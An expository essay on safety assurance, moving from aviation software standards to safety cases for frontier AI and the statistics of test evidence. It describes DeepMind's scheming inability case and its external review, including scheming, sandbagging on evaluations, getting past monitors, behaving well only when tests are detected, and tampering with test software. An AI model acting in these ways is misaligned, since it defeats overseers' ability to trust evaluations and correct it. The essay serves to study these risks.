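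*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) proposes an experiment in which one team would verify an existing open-source program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to Level D. Another team would verify the same program to Level C and then do the additional work for Levels B and A, and the researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent. This would be a fairer test than the C-130J data because the code would be the same at every level. It would still measure only the faults that verification finds, so researchers would have to estimate separately how many remained and how often those would endanger an aircraft.

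Thomas also argues, independently of the C-130J, that even SIL 1 sets a target too strict to confirm by testing, so engineers focus on satisfying the standard instead of making the system safe. He also disputes the economic case for having levels, which make sense only if better methods cost more. He points to several projects that achieved far fewer defects and saved money. If he is right, developers should use the better methods at every level.

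### What aviation's record supports

Defenders of process standards can point to a strong record. Daniels reported in 2014 that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of a certified jet in passenger service to software failure. Software has also saved many lives. Pilots who had lost their bearings used to fly working aircraft into the ground, which caused half of all aviation deaths, and according to Rushby, a software-based warning system has largely ended such accidents.

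Both men wrote before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, when flight control software acted on false sensor readings and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Daniels cites a similar pattern in a collection of earlier computer-related incidents, where the software had mostly done what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. One example is a Lufthansa Airbus that overran the runway in Warsaw. DO-178B covers whether software meets its requirements. Engineers examine whether those requirements are safe in a separate assessment of the whole aircraft, so the record is partly due to that assessment.

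Rushby suspects that other conditions also contributed. Investigators study every accident and incident, and their findings influence later standards. Passenger aircraft are fundamentally alike, and big changes come only every 10 or 20 years, so a committee can keep up. Few companies make aircraft systems, most have long experience, and Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers. Daniels adds the pilots. When a unit that supplies flight data failed on a Boeing 777 and upset the aircraft in flight, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

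An industry that adopted DO-178B without these conditions would copy only part of what may have kept aircraft safe. The same uncertainty is a reason for aviation to keep the whole standard. Daniels warns that people who want to save money propose dropping objectives they consider unnecessary, even though nobody knows which ones prevent accidents.

A standard also contains knowledge that a single project team would struggle to assemble. Rushby regards the committee that writes a standard as building a generic safety case for a class of systems. Its members argue over what could go wrong and what evidence would be enough, then publish the list of evidence without the argument. Someone writing an individual safety case has less support. Rushby mentions the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006. An independent review found its safety case worthless.

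Rushby thinks systems that comply with a good standard are very likely to be adequately safe, provided they are the kind the standard was written for. An unusual system may receive too much scrutiny in one area and too little in another. Without an argument for why the system is safe, nobody may notice, and the regulator may certify a system it should have rejected. Rushby thinks aircraft suit a common standard better than medical devices do, because medical devices differ so much from one another.

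### Why the inference is weaker for AI

The conditions Rushby lists for aviation are mostly absent from AI. RTCA issued the first version of its software guideline in 1982 and had revised it three times by 2012. A developer of general-purpose AI may replace its main model within months, and customers use each model for such different tasks that it is unclear what would correspond to a flight hour. Robotaxi companies can at least count miles and collisions, but they too have to determine whether a network's record still applies after they retrain it.

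Outcome data are scarcest for the worst harms. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the hypothetical model's chance of causing a catastrophe had to be below one in ten million per year. Suppose developers had built 50 models by the same process, and each had been in use for three years without a catastrophe. Those 150 model-years would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of 2% per model per year, which is 200,000 times the target. Such a record would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the process was good enough.

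Engineers who assign levels also need to know in advance what the system will do. They ask what would happen if the braking function failed, and set the level accordingly. The developer of a general-purpose model learns much of what it can do only by testing it after training, and users discover more. A model trained to write software may turn out to be good at finding security holes in other people's code. The developer would have set the rigour of its data checks and reviews to suit a coding tool, and would learn of the more dangerous capability after most of that work was done.

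DO-178B relies on a chain from requirement to design to code to test, and training a neural network breaks that chain. The network's code consists largely of multiplications and additions, and it stays the same whatever the network has learned. A handful of inputs might exercise every branch, so a developer could achieve full MC/DC without learning anything about how the network behaves in fog. Engineers also can't trace each of millions of learned parameters to a requirement. Hawkins instead traces requirements to the training data for his stop-sign detector. This gives developers good reasons for choosing their data, but they still have to test what the network learned from it.

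The argument that a program probably has no faults does not apply here either. Hawkins's detector can miss a stop sign in 5% of the relevant frames and still meet its requirement. It will make mistakes, so *q* is effectively 1, and the developer has to measure *f* and show that the rest of the vehicle can cope with failures at that rate.

A more basic difficulty with the likeness premise is that applying it requires knowing which similarities matter. Two language models may come from the same company and process but differ in size, training data and access to tools. If experts have little confidence about which measures make a frontier system safe, as Buhl and colleagues report, they can hardly be confident about which differences between two such systems are harmless.

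### Process evidence in a supporting role

Process evidence has a more modest use that doesn't require a track record of safe systems. Habli and colleagues propose that developers argue for safety from evidence about the product, and use process evidence to show that the product evidence is trustworthy. Weaver and colleagues call process evidence used this way "backing" evidence.

One example is software in an air-to-air missile, which must not cause a premature launch. The target for this failure is 2 × 10⁻⁸. Two components of different design guard against it, so each can have a less strict target, provided they are different enough not to fail together. For one component, the developer provides a mathematical analysis of its states and the results of black-box tests, which check what the software does without examining its internal workings. The developer argues separately that the tests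 can be trusted because the testers were qualified and independent of the designers, the test cases covered every safety requirement, and the team ran them on the final code and the intended hardware.

This only partly closes the gap. Habli and colleagues cannot put a precise figure on the relaxed target, and they admit that judgements of assurance are always subjective. But a reviewer can see the developer's judgement and dispute it, whereas under a purely prescriptive standard, the committee made that judgement years earlier for systems in general.

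British nuclear regulators ask for evidence about both the process and the product. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* (Guerra and Sheridan, 2014) describes a safety case with two "legs". The first shows that the manufacturer developed the system well, and the second provides independent checks of the finished product and its tests. If assessors find a weakness in the production process, the operator has to compensate with measures aimed at that weakness.

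Guerra and Sheridan, who assess "smart" instruments (sensors that contain software), have learned to distinguish two reasons why process records may be missing. The maker of an old instrument may have worked carefully but lost the documents, in which case tests, code analysis and years of field data can make up for much of the loss. Another maker may never have tracked its versions, which makes even good test results doubtful because nobody can tell whether they apply to the instrument on sale. An AI developer that updates its model every few weeks could easily end up in the same position, with an excellent evaluation report but no record of which version was tested.

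## What a system-specific safety case must establish

Before a developer can argue that a system is safe, it has to state which version is being tested, which release decision the case supports, what the system includes, who will use it and how, which harms count, how likely those harms are allowed to be, and how long the conclusion will hold.

### What to settle before the argument

Reviewers need to know which release decision a safety case supports, because that decision determines how much evidence is enough. A company might ask 200 of its own engineers to try a new coding model for a month, or it might sell access to the public. It can stop the internal trial within minutes and knows everyone involved, so a case that justifies the trial may fall far short of justifying public access.

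The boundary of an AI system is harder to draw than that of a braking system. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, but developers surround it with software that assembles its instructions, keeps notes between sessions and lets it run programs. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) therefore analyses the "macrosystem", meaning the models, the other software and the people who keep it running safely. The paper's example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for restricting access. The users, online services and physical infrastructure around the macrosystem are its deployment setting.

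Researchers also define catastrophe differently. Clymer and colleagues suggest billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues used 1,000 deaths in their sketch of a safety case, and a team that reviewed a published case in 2026 used 100. An accident that killed 300 people would be a catastrophe only under that team's definition. If a developer leaves the term undefined, its reviewers may test a different claim from the one it meant to make.

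A limit on risk is hard to interpret without a time period. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe during one deployment window, the period for which a developer has permission to run the system. If the window lasts a year, this limit is 10,000 times the one in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. If it lasts a month and the developer renews it eleven times, the limit allows a risk of about 1.2% over the year. Clymer and colleagues also recommend stricter limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation, so a developer may need several limits for one system.

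The conclusion of a safety case can also become false before the period it covers ends. Users may discover new ways around the safeguards, and a system that learns during use may acquire abilities it lacked when the developer tested it. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether the case still holds and to revoke approval immediately if it does not.

### Six steps from a decision to a risk estimate

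Clymer and colleagues made one of the first detailed proposals for building such a case for advanced AI. They adapted it from failure modes and effects analysis, a method in which engineers go through the parts of a system and ask how each could fail and what would follow. A developer takes six steps:

1. Define the macrosystem and the decision, for instance to give 1,000 trial users access through a chat window.
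2. Replace the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" with a list of unacceptable outcomes. One might be that a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, leave the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions that do not depend on how the AI behaves, such as that outsiders cannot steal the weights unaided. Independent testers could try to break in.
4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to analyse, such as one model and the software that monitors its outputs.
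5. Estimate the risk that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. Estimate the risk that subsystems cause one together.

For the fifth step, Clymer and colleagues reject a model that treats the subsystems as independent, partly because developers would react to a failed attempt. Under that model, if each of *n* subsystems has probability *p* of causing the outcome, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a million copies with a one-in-a-million chance each, that is 63%.

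Suppose a developer commits to shutting down all its systems as soon as it catches one making a serious attempt to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe then occurs only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches any. If *s* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *c* is the probability that the developer catches it, the risk of catastrophe once attempts begin is *s* / (*s* + *c*). If *s* is 1% and *c* is 49%, this risk is 2%. To keep the total risk below 0.1%, the developer would also have to show that the probability of any serious attempt during the window is below 5%.

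This formula assumes that attempts do not affect one another. A system that fails without being noticed might learn something about the controls, so Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing it some practice attempts before measuring its success rate. The result also depends on the developer keeping its promise to shut everything down, however much that harms its customers, and no test of the model can show that the developer would do so. The sixth step is harder still, because it is impractical to train a thousand systems to cooperate against their developer and see how far they get.

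Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument for the fifth step and illustrate them with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant and could not steal the diamond under any circumstances. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could steal the diamond but does not. In a deference argument, the head of a security firm vouches for the diamond's safety. For AI, this means relying on the judgement of a credible AI adviser.

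Clymer et al. expect developers to start with inability arguments and move towards deference arguments as systems become more capable. Inability arguments are the most practical now, but they will stop working first, because a system able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. These arguments also require the developer to look hard for hidden abilities. The developer designs proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for dangerous acts, and trains the model on human demonstrations of them. The developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability only if it still fails the proxy tasks after this training.

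### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published an inability argument of its own in May 2025, in a paper by Mary Phuong and others called *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind claimed that its general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it had such goals. This spared DeepMind the harder task of showing that the model's goals were good. The argument has two branches:

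- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and the ability to use that knowledge.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that degree of stealth or lacks sufficient situational awareness.

If both statements are true, the conclusion follows. To support the claim that the model lacks the necessary abilities, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. If one set proved misleading, the other could still be enough, but neither would support the conclusion if a model with modest stealth could do severe damage. DeepMind supported the high stealth threshold by comparing AI with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would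 need similar skill to do the same.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) presents the findings of six outside reviewers. Each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months between them. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, had developed with John Rushby. In this method, a case's author sets out claims, arguments and evidence, and then author and reviewers look for defeaters until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Accepting a remaining doubt requires someone to assess the risk and explain why it is tolerable.

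The reviewers first read the case separately, to avoid influencing one another. They then worked together to check its scope and logic, model the system, trace possible routes to harm and weigh the evidence. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

### What the reviewers could not find

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in a release decision. The published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but a later version of DeepMind's safety framework calls the company's approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard they would expect for a release decision. If DeepMind meant the paper as research, some of their criticism is irrelevant. They praise the paper's argument as clearer than those in most public justifications. The table shows their findings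 on each matter a developer has to settle.

| Matter | What DeepMind specified | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Release decision | Internal deployment | Whether anyone relied on the case |
| System | "AI model X" | Whether this includes tools, memory and monitoring |
| Operational context | Use inside the company | Whether this means DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees; which teams, tasks and oversight |
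| Harm | "Severe harm" | A threshold |
| Acceptable risk | The model is "almost certainly incapable" of the harm | A target, and a reason to accept the remaining doubts |
| Period of validity | Immediate successors, within four months | Measurable conditions that would end it sooner |

The reviewers had to fill some of these gaps themselves. They defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, based on a New York law and a British government scale. They also modelled the system as eleven components, including the people who assign and review its work, the software that organises its tasks, its tools and its monitors. DeepMind's tests had mainly examined one component, the language model.

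The system's other components can supply what the model lacks. A model that cannot work out where it is running may find the answer in its instructions or in notes from an earlier session. An engineer may give it wider access than it needs, which would let it do serious damage without hiding anything. The reviewers therefore recommend that DeepMind show that the model can neither work out where it is running nor hide what it does, because a model with only one of these abilities might still cause severe harm.

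The safety case's period of validity is a further difficulty, because DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence was supposed to make the model safe. It was doing so because situational awareness makes a model more useful, as do the planning and creativity that stealth requires.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began. As the reviewers understood it, DeepMind had deliberately worded the claim broadly because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. DeepMind also had a chance to comment on a draft of the review, but the published version does not include a response. The original paper had already listed many of the defeaters. For example, AI can act faster than its overseers, the tests may be too narrow, and few people had provided the human scores for comparison. DeepMind still expected its conclusion to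 hold in the near future. The reviewers object that it did not estimate the risks these defeaters left or explain why those risks were acceptable.

### Does severe harm require exceptional stealth?

The reviewers looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Each company had a powerful channel to the outside world and its ordinary controls failed, so neither incident required exceptional covert skill.

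Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike clearly counts. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with a system that tries to cause harm. An accident shows that a dangerous change can get past the controls, but not how reliably someone could do this on purpose. Still, a saboteur whose change looked like an ordinary mistake might need far less stealth than DeepMind assumed. According to the reviewers, DeepMind offered only the comparison with employees to show otherwise, without worked examples or a formal threat analysis.

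### How strongly the tests support the claims

To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely those results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks and does not reliably behave in the situationally aware ways those tests measure. A release decision would depend on the claims that the model lacks these abilities in actual use, and the reviewers found only weak support for those.

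A model can fail a test of situational awareness for reasons other than lacking it. Nine of the eleven tests depended on noticing that a configuration file had to be changed, and a model might fail them because it was clumsy with tools or gave up too soon. Suppose a model without situational awareness would fail 95% of the time, and a clumsy model with it would fail 80% of the time. Failure would then be only about 1.2 times as likely for the model without awareness, so it would be weak evidence that a model lacks awareness. Most of the tests also took place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over many sessions.

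The evidence on stealth was uneven too. The reviewers considered two of the five tests informative, one that required the model to cover up its actions and one that required it to get past a monitor. A poor score on a third test, which required long-term planning, might show only that the model planned badly. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise a useful discipline but said its outputs were "not directly useful".

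### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. They did not try to show that severe harm would occur.

One counter-case to DeepMind's reliance on tests is that a model might sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. A model that knew enough to recognise a test of situational awareness could fail it on purpose, so the result is trustworthy only if the model lacks the ability being tested. DeepMind acknowledged the problem, but the reviewers found no measures against it, and they list the lack of a proof that the model did not sandbag among the main gaps. Such a proof would be hard to provide. Clymer and colleagues recommend training on demonstrations to reveal hidden abilities, but even they say that nobody understands well when this works. A developer could at least report how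 hard it had tried to rule out sandbagging. The reviewers add that tests of behaviour alone cannot provide the confidence a highly critical decision needs, partly for statistical reasons, and that DeepMind did not argue that they could.

Another counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind's stealth threshold depends on people supervising AI at least as well as they supervise employees, but DeepMind did not specify who reviews the system's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can switch it off. AI systems can produce more than people can read, and copies of one model may all fail in the same way. Overseers get tired, work under time pressure and come to trust automation. In one of DeepMind's own tests, according to the reviewers, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection. AI may also help write the software used to monitor it.

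The remaining counter-case is directed at relying on product evidence alone. The reviewers identify four ways in which good test results can mislead when a developer provides no evidence about its processes and organisation:

- The developer changes the model after testing it, and nobody checks whether the results still apply.
- The test software is faulty, or a model with access to the company's code has tampered with it.
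- Commercial pressure leads managers to weaken oversight, and nobody has the authority to stop them.
- The people responsible for safety lack the necessary skills, or work in a culture that discourages them from reporting problems.

Process evidence would have the supporting role here that Habli, Hawkins and Kelly proposed. The reviewers think any one of the four gaps is enough to undermine confidence in a release. But DeepMind might well have had the missing evidence and not published it. An outsider has reason to withhold approval when a document is missing, but cannot conclude from its absence that the company's change control or culture is poor.

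The reviewers noticed many of the defects on first reading. They say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case and asked for the missing system description and analysis of routes to harm before spending more time on it.

### Criticism from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York make a broader criticism of the recent literature on safety cases for frontier AI. They call these "alignment safety cases" and trace them to work by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues. Both groups recommended safety cases partly because other industries use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers cannot appeal to those industries' experience if they leave out the practices those industries rely on.

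Feakins and colleagues think safety arguments for frontier AI mainly omit what happens before the release decision. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because they made careful choices throughout its design, and tests such as bird strikes are only one step in showing that it is safe. By contrast, developers of frontier AI tend to finish a model and then argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong with it. Kelly criticised a similar habit in older industries, calling it the "historical view". Feakins and colleagues want the argument to include earlier choices, such as what to leave out of the training data.

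The criticism applies to Clymer and colleagues, who say they focus on deployment decisions, although they also require monitoring after launch. But the advice would be harder to follow in AI than in aviation. Engine designers have a good idea which choices make an engine safer, while a developer of frontier AI might document every training choice and still not know how much each one reduced the risk.

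Feakins and colleagues also object to defining harm only by its scale. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could cost billions of dollars, and who should decide. They would begin with a systematic list of hazards, remove those that can be removed, reduce the rest, and have a named risk owner accept the remaining risk. British regulators use the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which allows the owner to stop when the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

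Feakins and colleagues believe the principle of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) eases a problem with extreme risks. If the end of humanity counts as an infinite harm, even a negligible probability of it makes the total risk infinite. But no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm, so the owner could never stop reducing the risk. ALARP helps only after somebody has decided how much a smaller chance of catastrophe is worth.

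Feakins and colleagues also dispute a recommendation by Clymer and colleagues, who want independent experts to write a "risk case" on how a system could fail, for regulators to read alongside the safety case. The idea goes back to the inquiry into the Nimrod crash. Feakins and colleagues reply that its proponents meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. The counter-cases against DeepMind's argument are close to what Clymer and colleagues had in mind, and they exposed weaknesses, such as the lack of evidence about change control. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one review by people who chose the method themselves, but it is more relevant to using both documents together than the Ministry's decision not to replace one with the other.

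Feakins and colleagues present their own example in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The next level covers two hazardous events, in which a model deceives its developers about its goals or helps someone build weapons of mass destruction. For each event, the developer bases its argument on controls during development, deployment and later use. The structure has a place for evidence that DeepMind's case lacked. But the top claim is as general as DeepMind's, so a developer would still have to specify the system, the setting, the threshold and the period.

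### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made. Even a complete case can become a formality if the person who approves it does not understand it. A good case used to be fairly reliable evidence that at least the people who wrote it understood the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) argues that this is no longer so, because companies are in a hurry and AI can write a coherent safety case that nobody has thought through.

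One proposal is for decision-makers to sign a Personal Understanding Statement, itself a small safety case, whose top claim is that the signatory understands enough to make this particular decision. The statement covers four subjects: the argument for safety, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision and not an alternative. For each subject, the signatory should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict what would follow if something changed, challenge it, and say how it might need revising. Suggested exercises include defending the case without help from AI and responding to a plausible but flawed machine-generated argument.

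Nobody can master every part of a large case, so signatories may rely on experts, provided they say where they do so and why the trust is justified. They also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. A manager may not need to know how a test works if only its result matters. But if the decision depends on an assumption the manager does not understand, they must come to understand it, justify relying on someone else, or decline to make the decision.

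Barrett and colleagues tried the method over twelve weeks on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted engineers to write the robots' software with a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5. Barrett's team hoped to use DeepMind's case as a component safety case, the kind a supplier provides for a part so that customers can build on it. The case was of limited use because DeepMind had argued only about deployment inside Google, with Google's own oversight. DeepMind had also considered only severe harm, which the earlier review put at more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million.

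The team could not make a convincing case for the deployment the chief executive had first proposed. It narrowed the use to product development, extended the system boundary to include the company's procedures for checking software, and added controls. It also replaced the decision to deploy with a less critical one about whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. Barrett and colleagues count this as the method's main success, although team members played all the roles and had little real evidence.

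Barrett and colleagues designed tests of understanding for all four subjects but have not yet tried them on a decision-maker, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish someone who understands a case from someone who has rehearsed it. In a large company, the chief executive may rely on the chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. They leave open how the executive could show that trust in such a chain is justified.

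## What tests of one system cannot show on their own

Developers can calculate how much a long series of tests without a failure proves about a system's safety, but only if several assumptions about the tests are true. The test results cannot confirm most of these assumptions, so somebody has to examine how the developer designed and ran the tests.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a company wants to know how often its coding assistant deletes files the user told it to leave alone. It gives the assistant a series of tasks and checks after each one whether a protected file is missing. If the assistant fails each task with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

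The company wants to reject the possibility that the failure rate is *p* or higher. It chooses a significance level α, the largest chance it will accept that an assistant this bad passes every trial. It therefore needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

> *n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*)

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the company needs about 3/*p* clean trials.

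| Failure rate to reject | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Tests alone may therefore be enough for a modest reliability target, but not for aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour, which would require about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure.

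AI developers can test faster than aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once. A thousand copies that each finish one task a minute would complete 3 million trials in about two days. But if a person had to judge each result and needed five minutes per trial, the judging would take about 250,000 hours. The company would have to automate it and then trust the automated judge.

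The 95% figure means that an assistant with a failure rate of exactly *p* would pass only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the assistant is good enough. Suppose the company tests 20 versions in turn, each of which fails once in 10,000 tasks. There is a 64% chance that at least one completes 29,956 trials without a failure. A reviewer who sees only the successful report cannot know about the other 19 attempts, so the company has to record and disclose every attempt.

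Good systems can also fail this test. An assistant that fails once in 100,000 tasks has a tenth of the failure rate allowed in this example, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 trials. If the company then repairs the fault, it must restart the count because the system is now a new version.

### What the trials take for granted

To apply the formula to real use, a developer has to assume that the trials represent that use. Suppose the city shuttle described earlier, which was never tested in the dark, passes 29,956 daylight trials and then makes a fifth of its trips at night. The company has good evidence about the daytime failure rate but none about the night-time rate. The test results are compatible with the shuttle failing on every night trip, which would be 20% of all trips.

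A failure rate averaged over random conversations is also a poor guide to the risk of attacks. A phrase that disables a model's safeguards might not occur once in a million normal conversations, but as soon as somebody publishes it, every attacker can use it.

Trials can be dependent without anyone noticing. A company may create 30,000 trials by varying each of 300 situations 100 times. If all the variants of a situation pass or fail together, the company has only 300 independent trials, and it can reject a failure rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 10,000.

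The company must also detect the failures that occur. If its automated judge misses half of them, 29,956 trials without a reported failure are enough to reject a failure rate of 1 in 5,000, but not 1 in 10,000. The problem is worse with a model that conceals what it has done, because the better it does so, the fewer failures the company records.

The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. Retraining changes a model, and new instructions, a new tool or access to notes from earlier sessions can change it too. Engineers may have good reasons to think an update is harmless, but those reasons come from what they know about the update, not from the trials they ran before it.

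Test results are a guide to how a system will behave in use only if it behaves the same way in both settings. A brake cannot detect that it is being tested, but a language model may be able to, from clues in its instructions or artificial file names. If the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, running more tests of that kind gives no further assurance about its behaviour in use. This is one reason the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, including Robin Bloomfield, thought that behavioural tests alone could not justify a highly critical decision.

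Developers often list claims, such as that the trials represent real use, as assumptions without giving evidence for them. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) sees little difference between an assumption and any other supporting claim, because the conclusion depends on both being true. On this view, the claim that the trials represent real use needs evidence as much as the claim that the system passed them.

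### Starting from what the process makes likely

The calculation so far leaves out everything the company knew before testing. If the company used careful methods and reviewed its work thoroughly, it might have reason to expect a good system, and it would then need fewer trials to become confident.

Let θ be the prior probability that the system is free of a certain dangerous fault. Let *f*, as in the calculation for aircraft software, be the rate at which the system fails if it has the fault. A system without the fault passes every trial, while a system with it passes all *n* trials with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the system is free of the fault after *n* clean trials is:

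> θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *f*)ⁿ]

The table gives results for a fault that causes one failure in 10,000 trials. The priors are only illustrations.

| Prior θ | After 10,000 clean trials | After 29,956 clean trials | Clean trials needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.69 | About 51,400 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | About 29,400 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.99 | About 7,500 |

Evidence that raised the prior from 0.5 to 0.9 would be worth almost 22,000 clean trials, which gives developers a motive to choose a high prior.

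One possible justification for the figure of 0.9 is the record of earlier systems. A 2018 paper by Zhao, Littlewood and others covers how to make conservative claims about the "probability of perfection" of software from the operation of previous similar systems. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule from the 18th century, shows how long such a record would have to be. The rule starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. If all eight earlier systems were free of the fault, it gives a probability of 0.9 that the next one will be too.

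Showing that all eight systems were free of the fault takes a great deal of operation without failures for each one. The eight must also resemble the new system in the ways that matter. Researchers have only weak evidence that prescribed processes produce safer systems, and AI developers change their methods quickly, so a developer of frontier AI would struggle to defend 0.9 on these grounds.

For a full Bayesian calculation, the assessor needs a defensible θ and also needs to know how often the system would fail if it had the fault. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor commits only to beliefs that the evidence supports and then calculates with the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. Zhao and colleagues argue that this keeps the rigour of Bayesian methods and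 reduces the risk of accidentally misusing them.

The example above can illustrate a simplified form of the method. Suppose the assessor accepts a θ of 0.9 but has no idea what *f* is. After 10,000 clean trials, the chance that the next one fails is:

> (1 − θ)(1 − *f*)ⁿ *f* / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *f*)ⁿ]

The assessor tries every value of *f* and finds that the next trial is most likely to fail when *f* is about 1 in 9,600, and even then the chance is only about 1 in 250,000. A fault that caused more frequent failures would probably have shown up by now, and a rarer one would be less likely to cause a failure on the next trial. With a θ of 0.5, the worst-case chance is about 1 in 36,000, and with 0.1 it is about 1 in 9,000. If the assessor gives the system no chance of being free of the fault, no number of clean trials limits the worst case. The pessimistic method removes the need to guess *f*,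 but the result still depends heavily on θ.

Because nobody can claim that a neural network is free of errors, an assessor of AI would need a different starting belief, such as a probability of 0.9 that the failure rate is below one in a million. Substituting this belief would barely change the results after 10,000 trials, but the assessor would still need a reason for choosing 0.9.

A similar calculation applies to updates. Suppose the assessor is 96% sure that the old version was free of the fault and 90% sure that the update did not introduce it. The assessor can then be at least 86% sure (0.96 + 0.90 − 1) that the new version is free of the fault. The 90% has to come from evidence about the change, such as a review of what the engineers altered. If the company makes several updates without new tests, each one lowers this minimum further.

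### When the origin of a test result is doubtful

Process evidence can also support the test results themselves, and a small change to the formula shows how much that support is worth. Suppose there is a probability *b* that the tests could not have revealed the fault at all, perhaps because the engineers tested the wrong version or left out the relevant conditions. A faulty system then passes all *n* trials with probability *b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ. As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and *b* remains. However many trials the company runs, the probability that the system is free of the fault cannot rise above:

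> θ / [θ + (1 − θ)*b*]

With a prior of 0.5 and a *b* of 0.2, this ceiling is 0.83, and another ten million clean trials would not raise it. If the company could show that *b* was only 0.02, the ceiling would rise to 0.98. Here *b* is the chance, given that the fault exists, that the tests cannot reveal it. This chance may be higher than engineers expect, because the same mistake can cause the fault and keep the tests from revealing it. The shuttle's customer forgot to mention darkness, which left the detector unable to recognize people at night and also kept night scenes out of its tests.

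Habli and Kelly make a similar point without the formula. They argue that a lack of process assurance can undermine even the strongest-looking product evidence, and they want process arguments to address specific claims in the safety case. A general certificate that the company follows a rigorous process could not replace these arguments, because a reviewer could not tell from it whether this particular test set included darkness.

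For the coding assistant, targeted evidence might look like this:

| Claim about the tests | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The trials represent use | A record of how testers chose the tasks, and a comparison with tasks from real users |
| The trials are independent | A list showing which tasks are variants of one another |
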